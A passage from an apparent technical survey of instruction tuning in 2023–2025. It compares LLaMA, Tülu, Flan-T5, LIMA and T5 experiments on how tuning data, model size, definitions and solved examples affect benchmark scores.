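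## 2023 and 2024: tuning open decoder-only models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

At the end of 2022, researchers outside the large companies who wanted to tune a big decoder-only model could use OPT or BLOOM, both weak for their size. In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a decoder-only family with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, compared with 180 billion for OPT. With five solved examples in the prompt, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 46.4 on MMLU, close to the 175-billion-parameter OPT after instruction tuning (47.1).

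The tuning data also changed. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many teams wanted models that could answer any request, so they collected real conversations or had OpenAI's models write the answers. The answers in this newer data are much longer than those in the academic collections. They average 358 tokens in ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations that users had made public, compared with 31 in Flan V2, the enlarged successor to FLAN's data.

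### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of 12 datasets separately and then on two mixtures. The "human" mixture combines Flan V2, the reasoning collection CoT and two sets of requests and answers that people wrote from scratch. The larger mixture adds three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models. Tülu is the team's name for the LLaMA models tuned on the larger mixture.

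Besides MMLU and BBH, the tests were GSM8K (school maths word problems), TydiQA (questions in 11 languages about a given passage) and HumanEval (programming problems, here counted as solved if any of ten attempts works). AlpacaEval covers open-ended requests. Its score is the percentage of a model's 805 answers that GPT-4 rates above those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Tuning data, LLaMA 13B | Average answer, tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
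|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT (written-out reasoning) | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | 68 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
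| Human mixture | – | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No single dataset was best on every benchmark. Flan V2 gave the best MMLU score and the worst AlpacaEval score. Reasoning data nearly tripled the maths score, and code data improved coding performance. Six of the 12 datasets lowered the GSM8K score and eight lowered the TydiQA score. Wang, Ivison and colleagues attribute these drops to a lack of written-out reasoning and of languages other than English.

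AlpacaEval is a doubtful measure of ability. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, its scores correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer, so GPT-4, which judged the answers, favoured long and varied text. The 13-billion model tuned on ShareGPT beat the 65-billion Tülu by 70.5 to 61.8 on AlpacaEval, although it scored at least 9 points lower on each of the other five tests.

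### Smaller models gain more

Wang, Ivison and colleagues then tuned all four sizes of LLaMA on the larger mixture. Each cell shows the score before and after tuning.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, zero-shot | 31.5 → 44.8 | 42.3 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 57.7 | 58.7 → 59.2 |
| GSM8K, 8-shot with reasoning | 10.0 → 25.0 | 14.5 → 40.5 | 36.0 → 53.0 | 50.0 → 59.0 |
| BBH, 3-shot with reasoning | 33.0 → 38.5 | 39.3 → 43.3 | 49.5 → 51.9 | 58.1 → 54.4 |
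| TydiQA, 1-shot | 38.4 → 43.5 | 43.2 → 45.6 | 55.3 → 51.9 | 56.8 → 56.6 |
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 20.5 → 29.1 | 28.6 → 35.9 | 42.8 → 48.0 | 46.9 → 49.4 |
| Average of the five | 26.7 → 36.2 | 33.6 → 42.9 | 47.6 → 52.5 | 54.1 → 55.7 |

Tuning raised the average score at every model size, but the relative gain shrank from 36 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 28, 10 and then 3 per cent at 65 billion. The largest base model matched its tuned version on MMLU and TydiQA and beat it on BBH. The larger models could still have improved, since GPT-4 averaged 86 on the same five tests.

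On BBH, tuning lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's score from 58.1 to 54.4 when the examples in the prompt showed reasoning, but raised it from 46.2 to 48.4 when they showed only final answers. Two other tuning mixtures also lowered the score with reasoning, so the choice of mixture probably wasn't the cause. The pattern was reversed on GSM8K, where tuning raised the score by 9 points with reasoning and lowered it from 14 to 10 without it.

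The trend with size may partly reflect how the models were trained and tested. The two larger models were trained at half the learning rate of the smaller ones, and their training texts were cut off at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, which shortened many ShareGPT conversations. The GSM8K scores come from a sample of 200 problems. Neither the training differences nor the sampling seems enough to produce a steady decline across four sizes, but both could have reduced the gain at 65 billion parameters.

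### Why these small decoders gained when FLAN's lost

In 2021, Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the scores of decoder-only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on held-out tasks. In 2023, however, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters gained more from tuning than any larger model in its family.

LLaMA's better pretraining is the obvious explanation, but Wang, Ivison and colleagues also tuned a 6.7-billion OPT on the same mixture. With 180 billion pretraining tokens, OPT used about

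$$6 \times (6.7\times10^{9}) \times (180\times10^{9}) \approx 7.2\times10^{21}$$

operations, or somewhat more if it saw some of that text twice. The published estimate for FLAN's 8-billion model is almost identical, $7 \times 10^{21}$. LLaMA 7B used over five times as much. Yet tuning raised OPT from 25.0 to 32.6 on MMLU, from 3.0 to 13.5 on GSM8K and from 0.9 to 8.9 on HumanEval. A small decoder-only model doesn't need LLaMA's pretraining to gain from tuning. It does need it to end up with good scores, since LLaMA 7B reached 44.8 on MMLU after the same tuning.

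The newer, chat-like data can't account for the whole difference either. Tuning LLaMA 7B only on Flan V2, an academic collection in the tradition of FLAN's, raised its score from 31.5 to 45.4 on MMLU and from 33.0 to 36.0 on BBH. Its GSM8K score rose slightly, its TydiQA score didn't change, and its HumanEval score fell from 20.5 to 12.9. The full Flan V2 collection has more than 1,800 tasks, while FLAN's size test used about 40 datasets, so the variety of tasks may still have mattered.

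The Flan V2 run was also short, at about 77 million tokens from two passes over a sample of 100,000 examples. FLAN's models received three times as many tokens at a similar learning rate. It therefore looks less likely than it did from the 2021 results that FLAN's small models had just enough tuning to lose old abilities but too little to gain new ones.

Solved examples in the prompt don't explain the change either. Tuning raised LLaMA 7B's MMLU score by 13.3 points both with no examples and with five. Examples matter more in large models, where they give the base model much of what tuning would otherwise add. At 65 billion parameters, tuning raised the MMLU score by half a point with no examples but lowered it by 2.5 points with five (63.3 to 60.8).

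The largest remaining difference is in the tests. FLAN's test of model size held out whole categories of task, while the Tülu mixture included data chosen for reasoning and code, two of the skills tested. On closed-book question answering, one of FLAN's held-out categories, the 2023 results look more like those of 2021. Tuning on the Tülu mixture lowered LLaMA's score on TydiQA without the passage from 11.5 to 9.2 at 13 billion parameters and from 18.1 to 13.3 at 65 billion. Scores also fell slightly for OPT and Pythia, another open decoder-only family.

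Strict testing alone does not explain FLAN's result, because the 4.8-billion-parameter decoder-only model in the 2022 controlled comparison gained 9 points on held-out categories. The result probably came from a combination of the small number of tasks, the particular categories held out and well-chosen prompts for the base models.

### Flan-T5 against the LLaMA family

As LLaMA spread, the strongest open encoder-decoder was Flan-T5, Google's T5 tuned on the Flan V2 tasks. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared it with LLaMA models tuned on newer data, including Vicuna and Alpaca. Vicuna was tuned on ShareGPT conversations, and Alpaca on 52,000 instructions and answers written by a GPT-3 model. The benchmarks included DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic over a passage, and CRASS, which tests counterfactual reasoning.

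| Model | Base | MMLU | BBH | DROP | CRASS | HumanEval | Average, with tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | T5 | 49.2 | 40.2 | 56.3 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 47.4 (+29.2) |
| Flan-T5, 11B | T5 | 54.5 | 43.9 | 67.2 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 50.8 (+29.5) |
| Flan-Alpaca, 11B | T5 | 50.9 | 23.3 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 0.0 | 45.3 (+24.0) |
| Vicuna, 13B | LLaMA | 49.7 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 60.9 | 15.2 | 39.2 (+1.0) |
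| Alpaca-LoRA, 30B | LLaMA | 58.4 | 41.3 | 45.1 | 79.2 | 18.9 | 48.6 (+3.6) |

The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 averaged 8 points more than the 13-billion Vicuna, and the 11-billion version beat a 30-billion LLaMA. But the average overstates Flan-T5's advantage, because its tuning data included DROP, one of the benchmarks averaged. On MMLU and BBH, Flan-T5 led Vicuna by 5 to 7 points. It solved none of the programming problems, probably because T5's developers had filtered code out of its pretraining text.

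Tuning LLaMA 13B on Flan data instead of Vicuna's closes about a third of Vicuna's gap to Flan-T5 on MMLU and two thirds of it on BBH. Wang, Ivison and colleagues' LLaMA 13B, tuned on a Flan V2 sample much smaller than Flan-T5's tuning data, scored 51.2 on MMLU and 41.7 on BBH. The two 2023 studies' results are roughly comparable because they give nearly the same scores for the untuned 13-billion LLaMA (46.2 and 46.4 on MMLU, 37.1 in both on BBH with final answers only). Flan-T5 still leads by about 3 points on MMLU and 2 on BBH, with slightly fewer parameters. Chia and colleagues found no clear link between architecture and problem solving.

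In the writing test, each model responded to 200 requests for texts such as memos, poems and arguments about ethics, and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5. Flan-T5 scored 2.58 for relevance, while StableVicuna, a LLaMA model with additional training on human feedback, scored 3.21. When the prompt was to discuss whether ethics should constrain science, Flan-T5 wrote two sentences. StableVicuna listed arguments on each side, then wrote its own question about genetically modified food and answered it.

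Flan-Alpaca, a T5 model tuned on Alpaca's data, scored 3.51 for relevance in the writing test, the highest of the open models, which shows that the encoder-decoder design was not the obstacle to writing well. However, it scored about 20 points lower than Flan-T5 on BBH. On both architectures, then, academic tasks helped with problem solving and open-ended data helped with writing.

Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, ran a second comparison using relation extraction, the task of naming how two people or organisations in a sentence are connected. They presented the same sentences as a multiple-choice question, a format all six models had seen in tuning, and as a classification instruction that was new to the models. The scores below are F1 averaged over four datasets. F1 combines how many of a model's answers are right with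 how many of the relations it finds.

| Model | Familiar format | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 51.5 | 48.5 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 51.6 | 41.6 |
| T0++, 11B | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 23.8 | 15.9 |
| WizardLM, 13B | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Flan-T5 was far ahead in both formats, and every model did worse with the new instruction. T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, has the same design and size as the larger Flan-T5 but scored much closer to the LLaMA models, so an encoder-decoder design did not guarantee a high score. Ni and colleagues instead explain the gap by the LLaMA models' lack of training on standard language tasks. They did not test a LLaMA model tuned on Flan data, which would have separated the effect of architecture from that of training data.

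### Style or skill

Large LLaMA models gained little from tuning, which suggested that tuning might add little ability. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalized this into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for tuning.

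LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the team wrote the other 200. Crowdworkers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Bard's in 58 per cent and Davinci-003's in 65 per cent. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

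Zhou and colleagues also rated the answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in the tuning data, judging 45 per cent excellent and 20 per cent failures. Such a small sample can't establish much, but the result was early evidence that a large decoder-only model can handle new kinds of request after very little tuning.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) examined which tokens in a response tuning changes. They had a tuned model write a response, then gave the base model the text before each token and checked how highly it ranked that token. If the base model would have chosen the same token, tuning had not changed the choice of token at that position.

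LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. After LoRA tuning, the shifts were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences and in stylistic words such as "However" and "typically". Tuning all the parameters instead changed tokens of every kind throughout the answer. Larger models shifted less under either method, which fits the smaller gains in larger LLaMA models.

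GPT-4 rated answers from models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and useful than answers from models fully tuned on 326,000. Full tuning also led models to copy facts from tuning examples that answered different questions. When asked what causes the northern lights, one model explained where to see them, because its tuning data contained an answer about that. Human evaluators traced 87 per cent of the false or unhelpful phrases they checked from fully tuned models to related tuning examples, compared with 14 per cent for models tuned with LoRA.

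Part of this damage may come from the learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues used the same rate for both methods, two and a half times what Wang, Ivison and colleagues had used for full tuning of small models. They limit their conclusions to general chat data and say data built for a particular skill may behave differently.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test and the GSM8K-tuned model solved 46.5 per cent. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it chose the LIMA-tuned model's 84 per cent of the time and the GSM8K-tuned model's less than 1 per cent of the time. A preference test like LIMA's can therefore rank two models in the wrong order on a task with checkable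 answers.

They also separated errors of format from errors of reasoning. Format errors nearly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors continued to fall up to the full training set. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by $2^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and the task. Within the Llama families, larger models gained more from additional examples. That is the reverse of the Tülu trend with size, but here the models trained on the same kind of problem as the test.

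The Tülu results had already provided similar evidence against the view that tuning changes only style. On GSM8K, the prompts for both base and tuned models included eight worked solutions, which showed the form an answer should take. Tuning still raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 14.5 to 40.5, so it must have made the model better at producing correct solutions, or at least able to produce them much more reliably.

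### Tülu 3 and data aimed at particular skills

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for targeting skills in *Tülu 3*, for which they tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 939,000 prompts. They first looked for skills in which models trained on the older Tülu 2 data lagged, then collected or generated data for each. For variety, they had GPT-4o write maths problems and instructions from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented personas.

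The table shows results after instruction tuning alone. MATH contains competition math problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

| Model and tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Tülu 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| 8B, Tülu 3 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
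| 8B, Tülu 3 without maths data | 62.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 58.2 |
| 8B, Tülu 3 without persona data | 62.4 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| 70B, Tülu 2 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 33.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| 70B, Tülu 3 | 79.4 | 91.1 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 72.6 |

Removing the maths data lowered scores by 12 points on GSM8K and 8 on MATH, and removing the persona data lowered IFEval by 19 points. Neither change lowered MMLU, and even the move from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3 barely altered it at 8 billion parameters. The data mixture had little effect on factual knowledge but a large effect on maths and on following precise instructions, which supports a narrower form of the LIMA claim.

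Better data helped the large model almost as much as the small one. The new mixture raised the average score by 9.0 points at 70 billion parameters and 11.8 at 8 billion, and on MATH the larger model gained more (20.6 points against 17.5). The 65-billion Tülu's gain of only 1.6 points in 2023 therefore reflects the data of the time as much as the size of the model. It may also have been partly due to chance. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the 70-billion run with three random seeds, the average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a spread wider than that gain.

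They also applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 405B. After instruction tuning alone, it scored 93.6 on GSM8K, 63.4 on MATH and 82.4 on IFEval, compared with 91.1, 53.7 and 82.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Its average without safety tests was 76.3, close to the 78.1 of Meta's own tuned version. Preference training and reinforcement learning then raised it to 80.0. The recipe thus worked on a model about 37 times the size of the largest T5. These comparisons are all with other tuned models, so they don't measure how much tuning improved the 405-billion-parameter base model.

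The persona instructions covered the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, and the maths data resembled the maths tests, although the team had removed overlapping problems. These gains correspond to the easier levels of held-out testing. They show that data can add a skill, which is different from showing that tuning generalises across tasks.

Later work has made the dispute more precise. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a 2026 paper, defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on it. For a task $T$, a target $\delta$ and a given model $M$, this can be written as

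$$C_\delta(T \mid M) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{score}_T(p, M) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ that may use the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that having a pretrained model makes $C$ much smaller. In experiments on maths, translation and instruction following, pretraining brought strong scores within reach, but often only through programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning, cut this to less than a kilobyte.

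On this account, a model can gain an ability in pretraining but be unable to use it in practice until it is tuned, which is compatible with both LIMA's results and Tülu 3's. Reasoning has remained the hardest ability to reconcile with the view that tuning changes only style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a little supervised tuning was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter decoder-only model the form of an answer, while the improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning afterwards.

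## 2023 to 2025: single techniques tried on both kinds of model

The studies of LLaMA and its successors mostly compared whole datasets. Other researchers changed one part of instruction tuning at a time, usually on T5 models of 770 million to 3 billion parameters, which take little compute to retrain. Some repeated the experiment on a decoder-only model of about 7 billion parameters. These paired experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a technique carries over.

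### Choosing tasks by their sensitivity to wording

Large instruction collections contain more tasks than most teams can train on. In *Active Instruction Tuning*, Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing the tasks on which a model's answers depend most on the exact wording of the instruction. They reasoned that if deleting a few words from the instruction makes the model's answer much less likely, the model has not yet linked it firmly to a task and so can still learn from that task.

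To score a task, they let the model answer with the full instruction. They then delete each word of the instruction with a probability of 0.2 and measure how far the probability of that same answer moves. For each input $x$, they average the change over $k$ shortened instructions:

$$d(x) = \frac{|p(x)-q_1(x)| + \dots + |p(x)-q_k(x)|}{k}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the answer under the full instruction and $q_j(x)$ its probability under the $j$-th shortened one. The task's score is the mean of $d(x)$ over a sample of inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the pigeon question with a probability of 0.80, and three shortened instructions give "yes" 0.70, 0.50 and 0.85. The differences are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05, which average 0.15. If a second input averages 0.05, the task scores 0.10. The calculation needs no correct answers, so it can rank tasks that nobody has labelled yet.

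On the 770-million-parameter T5, Kung and colleagues began with 68 random tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and added 68 at a time, up to 340. They tested each model on the collection's 119 held-out tasks. At every step, models given wording-sensitive tasks scored 0.7 to 0.8 ROUGE-L points higher than models given random ones. This small lead was fairly steady, appearing in 16 of the 20 pairs of runs that shared a starting set and a number of tasks. The model scored 47.9 with 272 chosen tasks and 47.6 with 340 random ones, so the method needed about a fifth fewer tasks to reach a slightly higher score.

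A further test supports the idea that the score reflects how new a kind of task is to the model. Training on four word-analogy tasks lowered the scores of four other analogy tasks by 0.039 on average, and those of 620 unrelated tasks by only 0.002.

For the decoder-only test, Kung and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on chosen and random subsets of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, then compared the resulting models on 252 user requests. With ChatGPT as the judge, the model tuned on 1,000 chosen instructions won on 94 requests and lost on 70, and nearly all the rest were ties. The lead shrank to 86 wins against 76 losses at 8,000 instructions and disappeared at 16,000. Crowdworkers also preferred the models tuned on chosen instructions at sizes up to 8,000, but by only 8 to 13 requests, which could easily be chance.

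The effect thus looks weaker on LLaMA, though the tests differ too much for a firm comparison. The T5 experiment held out whole categories of task, but Alpaca's data have one example per instruction and no task boundaries, so the LLaMA experiment measures only how well the model handles new requests. Later work on data selection also omits large models. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) presents a selection method but does not test it on Llama 3 70B, because its authors lacked the computing power. They expect the method to transfer to larger models.

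### Definitions, examples and explanations

The tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions come with definitions, examples of correct and wrong answers, and explanations of why each answer is right or wrong. The Tk-Instruct team tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on different combinations of these and tested each model on held-out tasks presented with the same combination.

| Contents of the prompt | ROUGE-L |
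|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two correct examples | 49.3 |
| Definition and one correct example | 52.4 |
| Definition and two correct examples | 54.3 |
| The same, plus two wrong examples | 54.3 |
| The same, plus wrong examples and explanations | 52.6 |
| Definition and four correct examples | 53.5 |

A definition and two correct examples were enough. Adding wrong examples didn't help, and adding explanations lowered the score by almost two points. The team suspected that the model was too small to benefit from explanations, which would make this result especially unlikely to carry over. There is no sign that explanations start to help in an 11-billion-parameter T5. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a T5 of that size, tuned on random mixtures of all these elements, scored 58 with explanations in the prompt, while the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 62 without them.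 The two models were also trained differently, so the four-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of explanations.

In *PACIT*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make wrong examples useful. Their prompts contain a correct and a wrong example without indicating which is which. The model has to label each as correct or wrong before it answers the actual question, and the loss covers both the labels and the answer. They ran the same experiment on two sizes of T5 and on LLaMA 2 7B, using 60 training examples from each of 756 tasks. Each cell gives ROUGE-L on held-out tasks, first without and then with examples in the test prompt.

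| Training method | T5, 770M | T5, 3B | LLaMA 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 38.0 / 40.6 | 42.9 / 45.7 | 44.8 / 49.4 |
| Definitions and labelled examples | 33.3 / 45.1 | 38.5 / 51.1 | 42.1 / 50.7 |
| PACIT | 33.6 / 46.7 | 43.1 / 52.1 | 45.6 / 53.5 |

Two findings from T5 also hold on LLaMA 2, the decoder-only model. When the training and test prompts match, adding examples to the definition raises the score by 7 to 8 points on T5 and by 6 on LLaMA 2. Having the model judge the examples first adds another 1.6 and 1.0 points on the two T5 models, and 2.8 on LLaMA 2. Xue and colleagues suggest that stronger models get more out of the examples, but they compared only one decoder-only model, so the larger gain could be due to its size, architecture or pretraining. They did not test adding wrong examples or explanations separately, so the T5 findings on those two additions are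 still unchecked on a decoder-only model.

### Training with most of the instruction missing

Higher scores from adding a definition do not show that the model understands it. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned the 770-million-parameter T5 on definitions stripped of nearly all their content. For classification tasks, they left only the permitted answers. For example, the definition for a task of choosing which of two middle sentences makes a short story implausible became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks, they removed the definition entirely. The models scored almost as well as those trained and tested with full definitions.

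They also replaced the solved examples in the training prompts with wrong ones. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference as long as the test prompts contained correct examples. With 200 per task, training on prompts with correct examples worked slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered every model's scores, mainly on word analogies, so the tuned models did use the examples in those prompts.

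Much of the tuning gain came from learning the form of an answer. Before tuning, 27 per cent of the T5's answers to classification tasks were among the permitted ones, and 13 per cent were correct. After training on a single example per task, these figures rose to 97 and 43 per cent. Choosing at random among the permitted answers would give 42.6 per cent correct. With 200 examples per task, the model got 52 per cent correct, so it eventually learned more than the format.

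Format also explains much of T0's poor result on Tk-Instruct's tests. Only 65 per cent of T0's answers on classification tasks were among the permitted options. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those options, its accuracy rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Under the same restriction, a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct model tuned on 10 examples per task scored lower, at 47 per cent.

The repeat on LLaMA 7B gave a similar picture. The columns show exact matches on classification tasks and ROUGE-L on the others.

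| LLaMA 7B | Classification | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, full definitions | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| Tuned and tested with full definitions | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Tuned and tested with stripped definitions | 56.6 | 45.8 |

Stripped definitions preserved 95 per cent of the tuning gain on classification. That figure overstates how well they worked, because the untuned model scored far below random guessing. Full definitions brought the model 16.6 points above the guessing rate of 42.6, and stripped ones 14.0 points above it, so stripping removed about a sixth of the useful gain. The original finding therefore holds on this decoder, though the loss is somewhat larger than on the small T5.

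These experiments do not show that a model can do without any description of the task. The prompts with stripped definitions still contained one or two solved examples, and the prompts with wrong examples still contained the definition, so the model could always infer the task. Alpaca, which had learned from instructions without such examples, depended more on the definition. When Kung and Peng tested it on these tasks with no further tuning, stripping the definitions lowered its score by 3 points on classification but by almost 10 on the other tasks.

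### Larger models use more of the definition

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) marked which parts of each task definition describe the input, the action, the output and the labels. They retrained three encoder-decoder models with one kind of content removed at a time, keeping two solved examples in every prompt. They measured ROUGE-L on 76 held-out tasks.

| Definition in the prompt | BART, 400M | T5, 770M | T5, 3B |
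|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| All the words in shuffled order | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Without the description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without secondary details | 39.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Without the labels and their meanings | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Only category, domain, type of reasoning and labels | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |

At 3 billion parameters, a bare list of facts about the task worked nearly as well as a full definition, which agrees with Kung and Peng. But the gain from including a definition grew from 1.5 points on BART to 4.0 on the smaller T5 and 9.4 on the larger one. Secondary details made no difference on the two smaller models and added 1.5 points on the largest.

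Yin and colleagues also deleted phrases from the definitions as long as performance did not fall. The 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 53.1 with the remaining 41 per cent of the words, up from 50.3 with the full definitions. They chose the deletions using 100 examples of each task, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the prompt to the task.

Yin and colleagues rewrote every definition as short entries for input, action and output, and added a preliminary round of training on such entries. This raised scores on the official test tasks by about 4 points for BART and the smaller T5, but by 2 for the larger T5. If these trends continue, a bigger model should benefit more from a detailed definition and less from a tidier format. Yin and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters and acknowledge this gap. LLaMA 7B lost about 3 points with stripped definitions, which fits the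 trend, but it is a single model with a different architecture.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, later tested damaged instructions on newer decoder-only models. They tuned Qwen-2.5 at 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion on about 123,000 examples, varying the share of damaged instructions from none to all. The types of damage included deleting, shuffling or misspelling a quarter of the words. They conclude that damaged instructions can improve results in some cases.

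Damaging every training instruction barely changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on undamaged tests, which was 66.0 against 65.8 on MMLU and 58.4 in both cases on GSM8K. On BBH, accuracy rose from 63.0 to 66.2, but it was just under 63 when half or three quarters of the instructions were damaged, so the damage had no steady effect. Qwen-2.5 7B scored about 74.3 on MMLU with every mixture of damaged and undamaged instructions.

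The untuned models had almost the same scores, so this is weaker confirmation of the T5 results than it appears. Llama-3.1 8B scored 65.8 on MMLU before any tuning, and Qwen scored 74.3. A test on which tuning adds nothing cannot show which part of the tuning data matters. The damage was also mild enough to leave most instructions readable, whereas shuffling all the words of a definition lowered the 3-billion-parameter T5's score by five points. Alajrami and colleagues do establish that, for these two models, careless wording in the tuning data does little harm to benchmark scores.

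### Mixing prompts with and without solved examples

T0 and FLAN were trained on prompts without solved examples, and Tk-Instruct on prompts with them. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) mixed the two formats when training a 3-billion-parameter T5. Zero-shot scores improved when prompts with examples made up 5 per cent of the mix, and few-shot scores improved when prompts without examples made up 10 per cent. They had expected each format to gain at the other's expense. Scores were best when anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of prompts contained examples.

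Training on prompts with examples has a large few-shot benefit. Removing all such prompts from the full Flan mixture lowered the few-shot score from 52.4 to 38.7 on MMLU and from 39.3 to 30.8 on BBH. The zero-shot benefit is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Without those prompts, the zero-shot score fell by 3 points on MMLU but rose by 1.4 on BBH and by 3.1 on a set of reasoning tasks.

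OPT-IML tested the same idea on the 30-billion-parameter OPT and got the opposite result. Training prompts included up to five solved examples, though most had none. A second version also computed the loss on the examples, starting from the answer to the first one. The averages cover all levels of held-out testing.

| Training prompts with added examples | Loss computed on | Zero-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
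| None | Final answer | 44.7 | 56.0 |
| 7.5% | Final answer | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| 7.5% | Examples and final answer | 44.5 | 54.8 |
| 32.9% | Final answer | 43.8 | 53.8 |
| 32.9% | Examples and final answer | 45.2 | 55.0 |

Every version lowered the 5-shot average, which it was expected to raise. The drops were mostly in tasks where the model has to write its answer. When 7.5 per cent of prompts contained examples and training used the ordinary loss, 5-shot word analogy fell from 55.9 to 36.5 and reasoning from 18.3 to 3.3. On MMLU, where the model only ranks given options, 5-shot accuracy stayed level or rose by up to 2.7 points.

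The team traced much of the problem to formatting. They had always separated the examples with three line breaks, and the model seemed to have overfitted to that separator. Using a different separator at test time largely fixed the outputs. They thought varying the separator during training might prevent the problem, but left examples out of the final recipe instead.

In the Flan mixture, Longpre and colleagues had already varied the separators, the spacing, the listing of answer options and the position of the instruction. They name templates and the handling of mixed prompts as the most likely differences between their tuning and OPT-IML's, but they didn't test either separately. The reversal therefore looks more like a formatting fault than a property of decoder-only models. Tuning OPT with varied separators would show which it is.

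The PACIT experiment supports this reading, because it used one format for both architectures. Training with examples raised few-shot scores by about 5 points on the two T5 models and by 1.4 on LLaMA 2, so the examples did not harm the decoder-only model's few-shot performance. The same training lowered zero-shot scores by 4 to 5 points on T5 and by 2.7 on LLaMA 2. Only 3 per cent of the training prompts had no examples, well below the 10 per cent at which Longpre and colleagues found good performance in both zero-shot and few-shot settings.

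### Reversed tasks and balanced sources

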